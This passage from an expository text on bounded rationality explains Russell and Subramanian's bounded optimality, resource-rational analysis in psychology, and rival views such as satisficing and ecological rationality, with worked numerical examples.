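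The ideal agent and the boundedly optimal agent now have parallel definitions. In both, "argmax" means the option that gives the highest value:

fₒₚₜ = argmax of V(f, E) over all agent functions f

lₒₚₜ = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all programs l in L(M).

Here V(l, M, E) is the value of the agent function that l produces on M. The two lines differ only in their sets of candidates, which they score in the same way. The candidates for fₒₚₜ include agents that no machine could run, and its definition doesn't include M. The candidates for lₒₚₜ are all the programs that M can run. The score of lₒₚₜ is the bounded optimum for that machine and task environment.

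Suppose a chess computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits. It can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but their number is finite, so under tournament conditions at least one has an expected score that no other exceeds. Russell and Subramanian do not identify that program. Finding the best program can be far harder than defining it, so they prove their results for much simpler machines.

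### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

One such machine can only run a fixed sequence of decision rules. Each rule takes a certain time and then recommends an action of a certain quality, meaning its expected reward. When the deadline arrives, the agent takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules. Rule r₁ has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r₂ has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r₃ has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, and the agent gets a signal when it does.

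Suppose the agent runs all three in order. It finishes r₁ after 2 seconds and r₂ after 7. It would finish r₃ after 14, which is always too late. With probability 0.2, the deadline comes before r₁ finishes and the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.5, it comes between 2 and 7 seconds and the reward is 0.2. With probability 0.3, it comes later and the reward is 0.5. The program's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

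Suppose instead that the agent runs only r₃, the rule with the best recommendations. With probability 0.3, the deadline comes after 7 seconds and the agent has an answer worth 0.7. It has no answer otherwise, so the program's value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The same method gives the values of some other programs.

| Program | Quality of the answer available | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ alone | 0.2 from 2 seconds | 0.16 |
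| r₂ alone | 0.5 from 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| r₃ alone | 0.7 from 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| r₁, then r₃ | 0.2 from 2 seconds, 0.7 from 9 seconds | 0.21 |
| r₁, then r₂, then r₃ | 0.2 from 2 seconds, 0.5 from 7 seconds | 0.25 |

The bounded optimum is 0.25, which can be reached by running r₂ alone or by running all three. Starting with r₁ provides an answer worth 0.2 during the five seconds that r₂ takes, but delays r₂'s answer, worth 0.5, by two seconds. The gain and the loss are equal, since 0.2 × 5 = 0.5 × 2. Running r₁ first would raise the value to 0.30 if r₁ had a quality of 0.3, and lower it to 0.20 if r₁ had a quality of 0.1.

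r₃ makes the best recommendations of the three rules, so comparing the agents' decisions with an ideal agent's would favour it. It comes second here because the agent often has to act before the rule has finished. Judging a program also differs from judging an action. If the deadline happens to fall at 8 seconds, the agent that runs all three rules gets 0.5, when r₃ alone would have given it 0.7. This doesn't make its program worse, because nobody could have known when the deadline would fall.

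If the deadline is known, a fallback such as r₁ is unnecessary. Russell and Subramanian prove (Theorem 1) that the best program is then the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. That rule is r₃ for a deadline at 10 seconds, r₂ for one at 6 seconds, and r₁ for one at 3 seconds.

Their Theorem 2 covers tasks that have no deadline but lose a fixed amount of value, c, with every second, as when a taxi is waiting. The best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost to the time it takes, q − ct. Anna's decision about the weather data has this form if every morning is like the one described earlier. A glance leaves her with an expected loss of 1.4 units. If she reads the data properly for ten minutes, she carries the umbrella and loses 1 unit plus the value of the ten minutes. She should therefore read the data properly if a minute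 is worth less than 0.04 units to her, and glance at them if it is worth more.

Finding the best program is harder when the deadline is uncertain, because the best program may be a sequence of rules. At least one optimal sequence always has its rules in increasing order of quality, but 40 rules can form 2⁴⁰ sequences ordered this way, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid trying them all by working out the best way to reach each rule at each possible time, and building longer sequences out of the best shorter ones. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of rules, multiplied by the rules' total running time. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, …, 40 seconds, this product is about 1.3 million.

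### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian tried their method on a simulated mail sorter, a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 unit of utility and a wrongly sorted one 0. The sorter can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time and is worth between 0 and 1. It must deal with each letter before the next one arrives, and the time between letters varies at random.

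The sorter could choose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which gives 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. They compared four programs:

- the best sequence of networks, as found by their method
- the best single network
- the network that would finish before the next letter 50% of the time
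- the network that would finish 90% of the time

All four could reject a letter if no network had finished.

The best sequence and the best single network both achieved the most utility per second at around six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better with no extra computing power. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, since a quick network had usually produced some answer before the next letter arrived. When letters arrived faster, a few short networks did better than one longer one. The program built around a 90% chance of finishing did badly with fast arrivals, and the one built around a 50% chance did far worse than the best single network when the average gap between letters was more than five seconds.

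In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap at 20 seconds but made the gaps more irregular. The best sequence performed almost the same as before, but its lead over the best single network grew. They conclude that an agent in an unpredictable environment should probably have several default responses, ranging from sophisticated ones to crude ones that an ideal agent would not need.

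This was a simulation that assumed an accuracy curve and gave the method the correct distribution of arrival times. It shows that a proof about programs can lead to better behaviour on the same hardware, but 7% is not an estimate of what a post office would gain. The winning sequence is the best sequence of those 40 networks, not the best of all the programs that a chip could hold.

Which program is boundedly optimal depends on L(M), the set of programs that the machine can run. If a sorter can run only one network per letter, the best single network is boundedly optimal. If it can run several in turn, that network is no longer optimal, because the sequence performs about 7% better. The processor is equally fast in both cases, so the difference comes only from L(M).

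### The case for replacing the ideal

Zynda's machinist works from a drawing of a cylinder that no lathe can turn. Russell and Subramanian would have the machinist aim for the best part that this lathe can produce. Russell describes the aim as a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution". A best program exists because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, and a finite set of scores has a highest member. The argument requires the machine to be finite, as every machine built so far is, because in an infinite set every program might be slightly worse than some other.

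The definition also gives a single ranking of programs for a given machine and task environment, because each program has one score. Clara and Dmitri changed places when the measure of incoherence changed, but the order of two chess programs is settled once the tournament and the values of a win and a draw are fixed. Programs that fall short of the optimum also have scores, and Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on how far short the programs they build from learned rules can fall. They also offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if it would match any rival when given a machine faster or larger by a constant factor.

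Finally, the definition of lₒₚₜ does not include resemblance to the ideal agent. Russell and Subramanian begin with what an agent does, and leave open "whether it thinks at all". An agent may do well without having degrees of belief, so we can judge Yasho without first representing Yasho's state of mind as a set of numbers. Incoherence such as Bruno's counts against a program only to the extent that it lowers the program's score. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett was considering how a philosophy department should select its PhD students.

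A result from game theory shows that limits on an agent can even reverse the right answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two players without computational limits play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray every time. Abraham Neyman stated in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists for players with limited memory, and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later proved it. These players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. If the limited players behaved as much as possible like unlimited ones, they would give up the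 gains from cooperation.

The designer still uses the ideal agent's rule of maximising expected utility, but applies it to programs, averaging each program's results over possible environments. The program itself doesn't have to follow the rule. The probabilities and utilities can be the designer's own, as Icard notes of this kind of assessment in general. The definition also leads back to the ideal if the machine's limits disappear, since the best program on a machine that could run every agent function would behave as well as fₒₚₜ. Horvitz had likewise noted that a boundedly optimal system returns to ordinary rationality when it has enough resources to solve the problem completely.

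Russell makes a stronger claim, that the notion of a rational action "does not make sense for bounded systems". If an agent cannot calculate what it is supposed to do, Russell argues, the question of what it is supposed to do has no answer, and one can ask only which configuration would serve it best on average. This goes further than the mathematics justifies, because Russell and Subramanian's definition of fₒₚₜ specifies the ideal action at every step, even though no program can produce it in time. Carr could still say that the agent ought to take that action, just as Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. The better argument for replacement is about what a designer can use. An engineer can choose between two available programs by learning which scores higher, but learning that fₒₚₜ is out of reach doesn't tell the engineer which program to write.

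This argument works best when the designer can specify everything in advance. Russell and Subramanian first specify the environment, the utility function and the class of machines, then construct a program and prove that it is optimal. A psychologist studying people has to work in the other direction, from behaviour to a description of the machine and its task. Russell says that many researchers now interpret apparent human irrationality as bounded optimality, and that "if you make enough assumptions" the mistakes are those a well-designed program would make on human hardware.

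## The view that human thinking makes the best use of limited resources

Psychologists have to infer the mind's program from what people do, and many programs can produce the same behaviour, as Aronowitz's two models of the diner show. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a way to narrow the possibilities, which he called rational analysis. The researcher works out what purpose an ability such as memory serves and how best to achieve that purpose, then assumes that evolution and learning have brought people close to that solution.

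### From rational analysis to resource-rational analysis

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) lists six steps in Anderson's method. The researcher specifies the goals, models the environment, makes as few assumptions as possible about computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour, checks it against experiments, and starts again if the predictions fail. The goal of memory, for example, is to retrieve information that will be useful. A fact is more likely to be useful again if it has come up often or recently. The best memory would therefore make such facts easy to retrieve, and would stop searching when continuing was no longer worth the time. This model correctly predicted how practice affects the speed and accuracy of recall.

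The step about computational limits turned out to matter more than Anderson intended. Icard gives the example of Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories. An ideal agent would consider every way of grouping the objects and weight each grouping by its probability. Ten objects can form 115,975 different groupings, and twenty can form about 52 trillion, so Anderson could not calculate what the ideal agent would do. He assumed instead that the mind settles on one grouping and extends it in the most probable way as each new object arrives. A mind that works like this can go wrong if the first few objects are misleading, whereas the ideal agent would reach the same beliefs whatever order the objects came in. Anderson needed this assumption about the mind's limits to account for much of the data, including the effects of the order in which people saw the objects.

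Lieder and Griffiths conclude that rational analysis cannot explain mistakes that result from limited resources. To explain these mistakes, psychologists borrowed bounded optimality from AI. Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh did so in 2014 under the name "computational rationality", as did Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman in *Rational use of cognitive resources* (2015). The subtitle of the 2015 paper refers to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which is the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which is the steps it takes to solve it. Rational analysis had stayed mostly at the computational level. Resource-rational analysis moves towards the algorithmic level by including the mind's available operations, and the resources they use, in the problem. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*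 (2026), resource-rational analysis keeps the core claims of rational analysis but uses a utility function that penalizes the agent's use of cognitive resources.

Lewis and colleagues' study of reading, which Icard describes, shows what the change involves. Participants looked along a row of six four-letter strings and reported whether any was a non-word, such as "leil". The researchers took several facts about the visual system as given, including the time signals take to travel between eye and brain and the time needed to prepare an eye movement. That left two unknown numbers: how much evidence a reader gathers before moving on to the next string, and how much before pressing a button. Lewis and colleagues calculated the numbers that would earn the most under each of three payment schemes, whereas a conventional modeller would have chosen those that best fitted the participants' behaviour.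 Participants behaved much like the model with these calculated numbers.

### The best mind and the best heuristic

Lieder and Griffiths define resource rationality in three stages. The first definition (their Equation 2) applies bounded optimality to a whole human life:

m* = argmax of the expected value of u(life history) over all minds m in M(B).

Here B is a person's brain and M(B) is the set of minds it could support. A mind takes everything the person has experienced so far and produces the next action. M(B) therefore corresponds to the set of agent functions feasible on a given machine. Lieder and Griffiths assume that the brain has a limited set of basic operations, so that a person can count and recall but cannot simply apply the laws of probability, and that each operation takes time. The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking. The world keeps changing while a person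 thinks, so slow thinking leads to a worse life history and a lower score.

Nobody could solve this equation for an actual person, since it covers every decision from birth to death. If life divides into separate episodes, however, a psychologist can ask which heuristic, or mental rule, would be best for one decision. The answer is Equation 3:

h* = argmax of { expected u(result) − expected cost(t, ρ, λ) } over all heuristics h in H(B).

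H(B) is the set of heuristics that the brain can carry out, t is the time the heuristic takes, ρ is the mental resources it ties up, and λ is the value of those resources per unit of time if the person used them for something else. The equation has the same form as Russell and Subramanian's q − ct for tasks that lose value with every second. Because it covers only one episode, a cost has to represent the rest of the person's life. The psychologist therefore has to supply a value for λ, which Equation 2 did not require. If that value is wrong, the equation will select a heuristic that suits the episode but not the person's life as a whole.

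Equation 3 also assumes that the heuristic is optimal for the environment as it really is. People know their environment only partly, and a separate heuristic for every situation would be too much to store and choose between. Equation 4 therefore replaces the actual environment with the information i that the person has about it, from their own experience, from other people and from evolution:

h* = argmax of the average, over the environments that i leaves open, of { expected u(result) − expected cost(t, ρ, λ) } over all heuristics h in H(B).

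People can make good use of limited resources without calculating how to do so before they act. In 1961 the economist George Stigler modelled shoppers who weigh the time it takes to visit another shop against what they might save there. Doing that calculation in one's head would also take effort. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually found a good heuristic already, so the person only has to use it. This avoids the endless levels of reasoning that worried Horvitz. But because learning and evolution also have limits, Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

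### Five steps and a worked example

Resource-rational analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use to approximate the solution, with their costs and the value of greater accuracy.
3. Find the procedure in that class with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
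5. If they differ, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

A simple choice shows how the steps work. The example follows *One and Done?* (2014), in which Edward Vul and colleagues asked how many possibilities a person should imagine before acting.

For step 1, suppose an agent repeatedly has to choose between a left and a right button, only one of which will pay. Each time, the chance p that the left button pays is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The ideal agent knows p and presses the button that is more likely to pay. Its chance of being right is the larger of p and 1 − p, which averages 0.75.

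For step 2, suppose the agent cannot read off the value of p but can imagine what will happen. Each imagined outcome, or sample, shows the left button paying with probability p. The agent takes a fixed number of samples and goes with the majority. If it takes one sample, it presses left with probability p and is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 2/3. In general, an odd number k of samples gives an average of

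3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)).

This is 0.700 for three samples and 0.714 for five. An even number of samples is no better than the odd number just below it if the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin.

Step 3 accounts for the time each decision takes. If pressing a button takes one unit of time and each sample takes s units, a decision based on k samples takes 1 + ks units. The agent's rate of success is its chance of being right divided by this time.

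| Samples | Chance of being right | Successes per unit of time if s = 0.05 | Successes per unit of time if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.6349 | 0.6601 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.6087 | 0.6796 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.5714 | 0.6803 |
| 7 | 0.722 | 0.5350 | 0.6750 |

If a sample takes a twentieth as long as an action, the agent should take only one sample per decision. In 1,000 units of time, it will make about 952 decisions and get 635 right. With five samples, each decision would be closer to the ideal agent's, but the agent would make only 800 decisions and get 571 right. If a sample takes a hundredth as long as an action, five samples per decision are best.

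Equation 3 gives the same answers if λ is the rate of success the agent could otherwise achieve with its time. When s = 0.05, the best available rate is 0.635 successes per unit of time. Taking three samples instead of one raises the chance of being right by 0.033, but the extra 0.1 units of time are worth 0.063 successes, so one sample is better. When s = 0.01, taking five samples instead of three raises the chance by 0.0143 and uses time worth 0.0136, so the extra samples are only just worth taking.

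In this version of the problem, one sample is best whenever an action takes between 3 and 39 times as long as a sample. If actions are quicker than that, the agent should guess. (Lieder and Griffiths, summarising Vul and colleagues, give a different condition for taking one sample, that the action takes at most three times as long as simulating it.)

When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they tend to pick each one about as often as it pays, which is called probability matching. If the left button pays 70% of the time and the right button pays the other 30%, a person who matches presses the left button 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time. Always pressing the left button would be right 70% of the time. Matching is therefore a mistake by the ideal agent's standard, but it is exactly how an agent that takes one sample per decision behaves. This model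 also implies that people should take more samples when more is at stake, and experiments have found that people match less as the money at stake increases.

The result depends heavily on step 2. If the agent could read off p as quickly as it takes a sample, deciding on a single sample would never be best. Even a small change to the class of procedures can change the result. Suppose the agent can keep sampling until one button is two ahead, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. It then takes about 3.1 samples on average and is right with probability 0.715. When s = 0.01, its rate of success is 0.693, compared with 0.680 for five samples, although its samples are no faster. Always taking five samples was optimal only because the first analysis left this rule out. Similarly, the best single network in the mail sorter was optimal only among the options first considered.

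In *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint*, Sanborn, Zhu, Spicer and colleagues (2020) accept that resource rationality can help choose between models that assume the same limits, but argue that it cannot settle basic disagreements about what those limits are. They favour models in which the mind works by sampling, partly because such models have been very successful at explaining behaviour.

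Whether an agent makes the best use of its resources also depends on what it knows. Suppose the agent spends half its time where s = 0.05 and half where s = 0.01, but cannot tell which is which and has to take the same number of samples in both. One sample gives an average rate of 0.648 successes per unit of time and three give 0.644, so it should take one. An observer who saw the agent only where s = 0.01 would think it should take five. By Equation 3 the observer would be right, because the agent loses 0.020 successes per unit of time there by taking one sample instead of five. By Equation 4, which takes the agent's ignorance into account, the agent is doing as well as it can. Carr's question of which limitations to hold fixed therefore applies to an agent's information as well as its abilities.

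### A method or a standard

Lieder and Griffiths say in one passage that resource rationality is a methodological device and not designed "as a new standard of normativity against which human judgments can be assessed". In another they call it "a more realistic normative standard" and suggest that psychologists should redefine a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality instead of from logic or probability theory. Lieder (2020) goes further and presents it as the "first realistic and mathematically precise normative standard of human rationality". Related work is also prescriptive. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) starts from the idea that people should use the strategies that make the best use of their time and mental resources, and *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) turns Equation 3 into a score for how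 resource-rational any heuristic is.

Using resource-rational analysis as a method requires different evidence from using it as a standard. The method succeeds if it leads psychologists to accurate models of the mind, which it can do even if people fall well short of the optimum. As a standard for finding mistakes in people's thinking, it can be correct even if nobody meets it, but only if the limits it assumes are people's real limits.

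Step 5 makes sense only for the spectator's purpose. A psychologist who wants to predict behaviour has good reason to change the assumed limits when the predictions fail, but one who wants to judge behaviour cannot change them just because people have failed to meet the standard. Lieder and Griffiths say that a resource-rational heuristic can serve as a standard only once researchers have established the limits empirically. They add that, in practice, modellers often have to estimate the limits by fitting their models to behaviour. On this view, the same model could begin as a hypothesis and become a standard once someone has measured the relevant capacities.

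Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds resource rationality convincing as a method but not as a normative standard. Colombo asks what would make it a requirement and considers two answers. The first is that it is a general rule for solving problems well. Its defenders might then borrow the arguments for maximising expected utility, such as the argument that a person who always does so is likely to do best in the long run. Other arguments appeal to Dutch books, or to the accuracy that incoherent believers like Clara forgo. But these arguments are disputed, and it is not obvious that they apply to an agent with limited resources.

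The other answer is that resource-rational thinking helps an organism survive and reproduce in its environment. Defenders of this answer would have to show that people who use resource-rational strategies do survive and reproduce more. Colombo adds that they could not show this just by repeating the cost-benefit analysis in Equation 4, because that would assume what they are trying to prove.

Colombo also asks when a departure from the standard counts as an error. Lieder and Griffiths allow that a resource-rational person may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and these will sometimes pick the wrong one. Unless someone specifies how close to the maximum a rational person has to be, it is unclear which of these departures are irrational.

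In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths base the standard's authority on Equation 2. A resource-rational mind is optimal because it gets the agent the most utility in the long run, within the limits of what the agent can do. This is a reasonable answer to the first question for anyone who already accepts expected utility as the measure of how well a life goes. It extends the long-run argument from choices to minds, and a mind with higher expected utility is better by that measure whether or not it resembles an ideal agent's. But it leaves open which minds belong in M(B), and a wrong description of M(B) would give the wrong standard.

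Their answer to the second question is less complete. They propose extending the theory to the choice of heuristics. A rational person would then choose well on average, but could still think too little on one occasion and too much on another. This explains why a single bad choice doesn't prove irrationality, but leaves open how far below the optimum a person's average can fall. They agree with Colombo that blanket claims about human rationality mean little, and propose that any assessment be relative to the person's own goals, limits and environment. They also deny having set out to show that people are rational. They see bounded optimality mainly as a way to search through possible mechanisms, which researchers then test.

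*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* reaches a conclusion close to Colombo's. It allows that the idea of a brain that is rational given its limits may be sound as a method, but finds too little reason to redefine rational belief that way. It also denies that the mind is rational because it approximates the ideal agent's calculations. The agent that takes one sample shows how little "approximates" can mean. Although it takes only one sample, it draws from exactly the right probabilities and would choose as the ideal agent does if it took enough samples.

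### Icard's general account

Icard's version of the theory covers any agent that runs a program, in a broad sense of "program" that includes neural networks and simple biological systems. For a program π, the basic equation is

V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where U is how well the program performs its task and C is the cost of running it. A program is resource-rational to the extent that V is high. Resource rationality is therefore a matter of degree, so a theorist can compare two imperfect programs without deciding how good a program has to be to count as rational. This takes some of the force out of Colombo's second question, though not for someone who wants a simple verdict of rational or irrational.

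U could measure points in an experiment, number of offspring, pleasure, satisfied preferences or moral goodness, depending on what the theorist means by things going well. Icard calls this a thin conception of rationality, on which being rational is just acting and thinking in the way that best brings about what is good for the agent. Icard therefore gives the standard only modest authority, because the theory's verdicts hold only for an assumed goal and assumed limits. That suits both of Lieder and Griffiths's uses. A psychologist looking for mechanisms supposes that the assumptions are true and tests what follows, while someone who wants to judge people has to show that the assumptions are true.

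Icard also says more about where costs come from. A resource has a cost because the agent could have used it for something else. When the theorist can list all the competing uses, a separate cost term is redundant, and it is enough to compare the programs that the agent can run, as Lewis and colleagues did for reading. But time and energy have too many uses to list. Theorists then measure the amount a program consumes, written C̃, and convert it into utility with a single factor β:

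V(π) = U(π) − C̃(π)/β.

Researchers often estimate β from behaviour, but they must use the same value for every program, which limits how far they can adjust the costs to make a particular result look optimal.

Icard regards resource-rational analysis as a fairly conservative revision of Anderson's method, and argues that adding limits should help with the original problem of too many possible programs, because harder problems have fewer good solutions. If only a few programs could do a task well on human hardware, one that a researcher finds is more likely to resemble the one people use. The argument requires the limits to be accurate and researchers to find at least one good solution, which is often very difficult.

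### Finding strategies and teaching them

*The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book that brings the psychological work together. According to the publisher's description, it offers a formal framework for understanding and improving human behaviour, along with tools for applying the framework and examples of its use. Its chapters cover how people choose strategies and learn to be rational, how strategies can be discovered, mental representations, and ways to improve decisions.

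To discover strategies, researchers have a computer carry out step 3. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* describes how they represent thinking as a sequence of decisions. At each point, the agent can either do another computation, which carries a penalty, or stop and act on its current beliefs. The computer searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward after subtracting these penalties, which is metareasoning done in advance for the agent. In the two-button example, the beliefs would depend on the tally of samples so far, and the search could consider rules such as stopping when one button is two ahead.

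Lieder and Griffiths report that this approach produced a heuristic that psychologists had not previously described. Participants chose between several bets whose payoffs they could see only by clicking. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the computer's solution was to look only at what each bet would pay in that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. A later experiment found that people use this strategy in the situations where it is best.

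The same search can find strategies to teach. Training in logic and probability tries to make people more like the ideal agent, whereas Lieder and Griffiths would teach simple heuristics that suit people's actual capacities. Teachers would need to know those capacities because, as Lieder and Griffiths point out, a strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in memory might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four.

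## The view that optimisation is the wrong standard for limited agents

Resource-rational analysis keeps optimality as the standard for a good mind but treats the mind's limits as part of the problem. Herbert Simon drew a different conclusion from the same limits. He wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". A satisficer examines options until one reaches a preset level of adequacy, called the aspiration level, and takes it without checking whether a later option would be better.

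### Satisficing

Suppose Anna is selling a bicycle. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100, waiting for an offer costs her €2 worth of effort, and she cannot go back to an offer she has refused. If her aspiration level is €a, she accepts the first offer of at least that amount. On average, she then receives €(100 + a)/2 and waits for 100/(100 − a) offers. An aspiration level of €50 leaves her with an average of €75 − €4 = €71. A level of €90 leaves her with €95 − €20 = €75, and a level of €80 with €90 − €10 = €80, the most any level can give her.

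If Anna knows all these numbers, €80 is just the solution to an optimisation problem. Satisficing is then one of the programs that may turn out to be best, so it is not a rival to bounded optimality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many economists understand bounded rationality this way, with the agent still maximising utility once we have listed all the constraints.

Satisficing becomes a rival to optimisation when nobody has calculated the aspiration level. Anna may have no idea what offers to expect, so she asks €90 because a friend got that much, and lowers the price after a week without a buyer. She may also care about a quick sale and a careful new owner, and have no rate for trading these against money. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory for such cases, in which the agent sets a separate aspiration level for each goal and raises or lowers it depending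 on what proves feasible. Anna has no single score to maximise, so she can say that a sale is good enough on every count, but often cannot say that it is the best. Engineers combine the two approaches when they train a classifier to be as accurate as possible within set limits on false alarms and running time.

Russell and Subramanian object that Simon's work produced no general account of how to build a limited agent. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they held the rest of the agent's design fixed. Simon also conceded a good deal at first when he described satisficers as people who "have not the wits to maximize", which suggests that maximising would be better if they could do it.

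### Ecological rationality

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd call a heuristic ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which a person uses it, and they judge fit by success in that environment. They describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics for different tasks. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of expecting the famous player to win a tennis match, and of catching a ball by running so that the angle of one's gaze stays constant, without calculating the ball's path.

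Tallying is one of the simplest of these heuristics. To predict something by tallying, a person

1. picks a few cues that bear on the question,
2. decides for each cue whether it counts for or against, and
3. adds up the cues on each side, giving them all the same weight, and goes with the larger total.

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes used equal weights in the same way to predict whether couples would describe their marriages as happy. He subtracted how often a couple fought from how often they made love. Only two of the thirty happy couples fought more than they made love, and all twelve unhappy couples did, so the sign of the difference correctly classified 40 of the 42 couples.

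Linear regression, the usual statistical method, gives cues the weights that best fit past cases. It therefore always fits those cases at least as closely as tallying, which weights all cues equally. But Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found in 1999 that tallying predicted new cases better than regression when the samples were small.

A simplified calculation shows how a tally with the wrong weights can predict better than regression. Suppose two unrelated cues deserve weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the cues and the noise all have a variance of 1. A tally that gives each cue 0.5 is off by 0.1 on both weights, which adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to its average squared error. Regression has to estimate both weights from noisy cases. The errors in its estimates add about 2/n after n cases, which is 0.2 after ten cases and 0.02 after a hundred. The tally therefore predicts better when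 there are fewer than about a hundred cases.

Simple heuristics can therefore be more accurate than complicated methods and take less work. This is an argument against complicated methods but not against optimisation as a standard, because a designer who scored programs by their results would also choose the tally when data are scarce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single heuristic of this kind predicts well on all the common benchmark data sets, although almost every data set has some simple rule that does. Success therefore depends on some process that matches the rule to the environment.

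Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and Thorsten Pachur object more directly that optimisation under constraints "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". On this view, a theorist who adds the time and effort of thinking to the agent's problem makes the problem harder, and so has even less reason to suppose that a limited agent solves it.

### The regress

Horvitz's worry about endless levels of reasoning applies to people too. To spend exactly the right amount of time on the weather data, Anna would first have to work out what that amount is, which also takes time. The economist Barton Lipman described the problem in the title of a 1991 paper, *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*. John Conlisk raised it in 1996 as an objection to fellow economists who add the effort of thinking to an ordinary optimisation problem. This creates a second problem, usually harder than the first,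 and solving it takes effort too. Wherever the economists stop, they have to assume that the agent solves the last problem without effort, which is the assumption they wanted to remove.

Results in computer science support the claim that the higher-level problem is often harder. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes an agent that must divide its time between improving a plan and deciding whether the plan is worth improving. Making that decision perfectly takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem. The agent then faces a further problem of the same kind, which is how to divide its time between planning and making the decision. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* covers three decisions, and most metareasoning systems have to make at least one of them. In one, the agent can look up only a limited number of facts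 about the state of the world and has to choose which. In another, it has to choose where to direct its thinking, which is hard even if evaluating each possible action is extremely simple. No known method quickly solves every case of any of the three.

The regress is a serious problem for an agent that must work out the best use of its time before using any of it. It does not undermine the definition of bounded optimality, since a program's score already reflects the time it spends at every level of deliberation. But something has to find the best program, and defenders of optimisation have given two accounts of what does.

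Russell and Subramanian assign the optimising to the designer, since "it is over programs that designers have control". A mediocre line of thought is hard to justify for an agent looking at one decision in isolation when a better one was available, but a designer can justify it because the program has to serve in every situation the agent will meet. The designer also optimises only once. With forty rules, the search for the best mail-sorting program takes roughly 1.3 million steps, or about one step for every eight letters if the machine goes on to sort ten million.

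People have no designer, so Lieder and Griffiths attribute the optimisation to evolution and learning. Others appeal to Milton Friedman's idea that people behave as if they had solved the optimisation problem. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues examine five readings of "as if" and conclude that none of them avoids the difficulty, and that such an explanation must still describe something computable with realistic resources.

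### Can evolution or learning find a good toolbox?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the case, n. For n = 60, a method that takes n² steps needs 3,600 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.15 billion billion, or more than 36 years at a billion steps a second. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one is slow. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no method solves an NP-hard problem both quickly and in every case. Most experts believe they do differ, but the question was still open in December 2026.

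Rich and colleagues apply these ideas to the adaptive toolbox. In their model, an environment is a list of situations. Each situation has certain events present and others absent, and certain actions count as satisfactory in it. The heuristics are fast-and-frugal trees, which check cues in a fixed order and act on the first one that holds. For example, someone deciding whether to accept a stranger's help might refuse if the stranger asks for money, otherwise accept if the stranger smiles, and otherwise refuse. A toolbox is a set of such trees together with one more tree that selects which of them to use. Its ecological rationality is

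er = (situations in which the toolbox picks a satisfactory action) ÷ (all situations).

Adaptation has to find a toolbox of limited size for which er reaches some minimum. The model does not specify whether biological evolution, culture or individual learning finds it.

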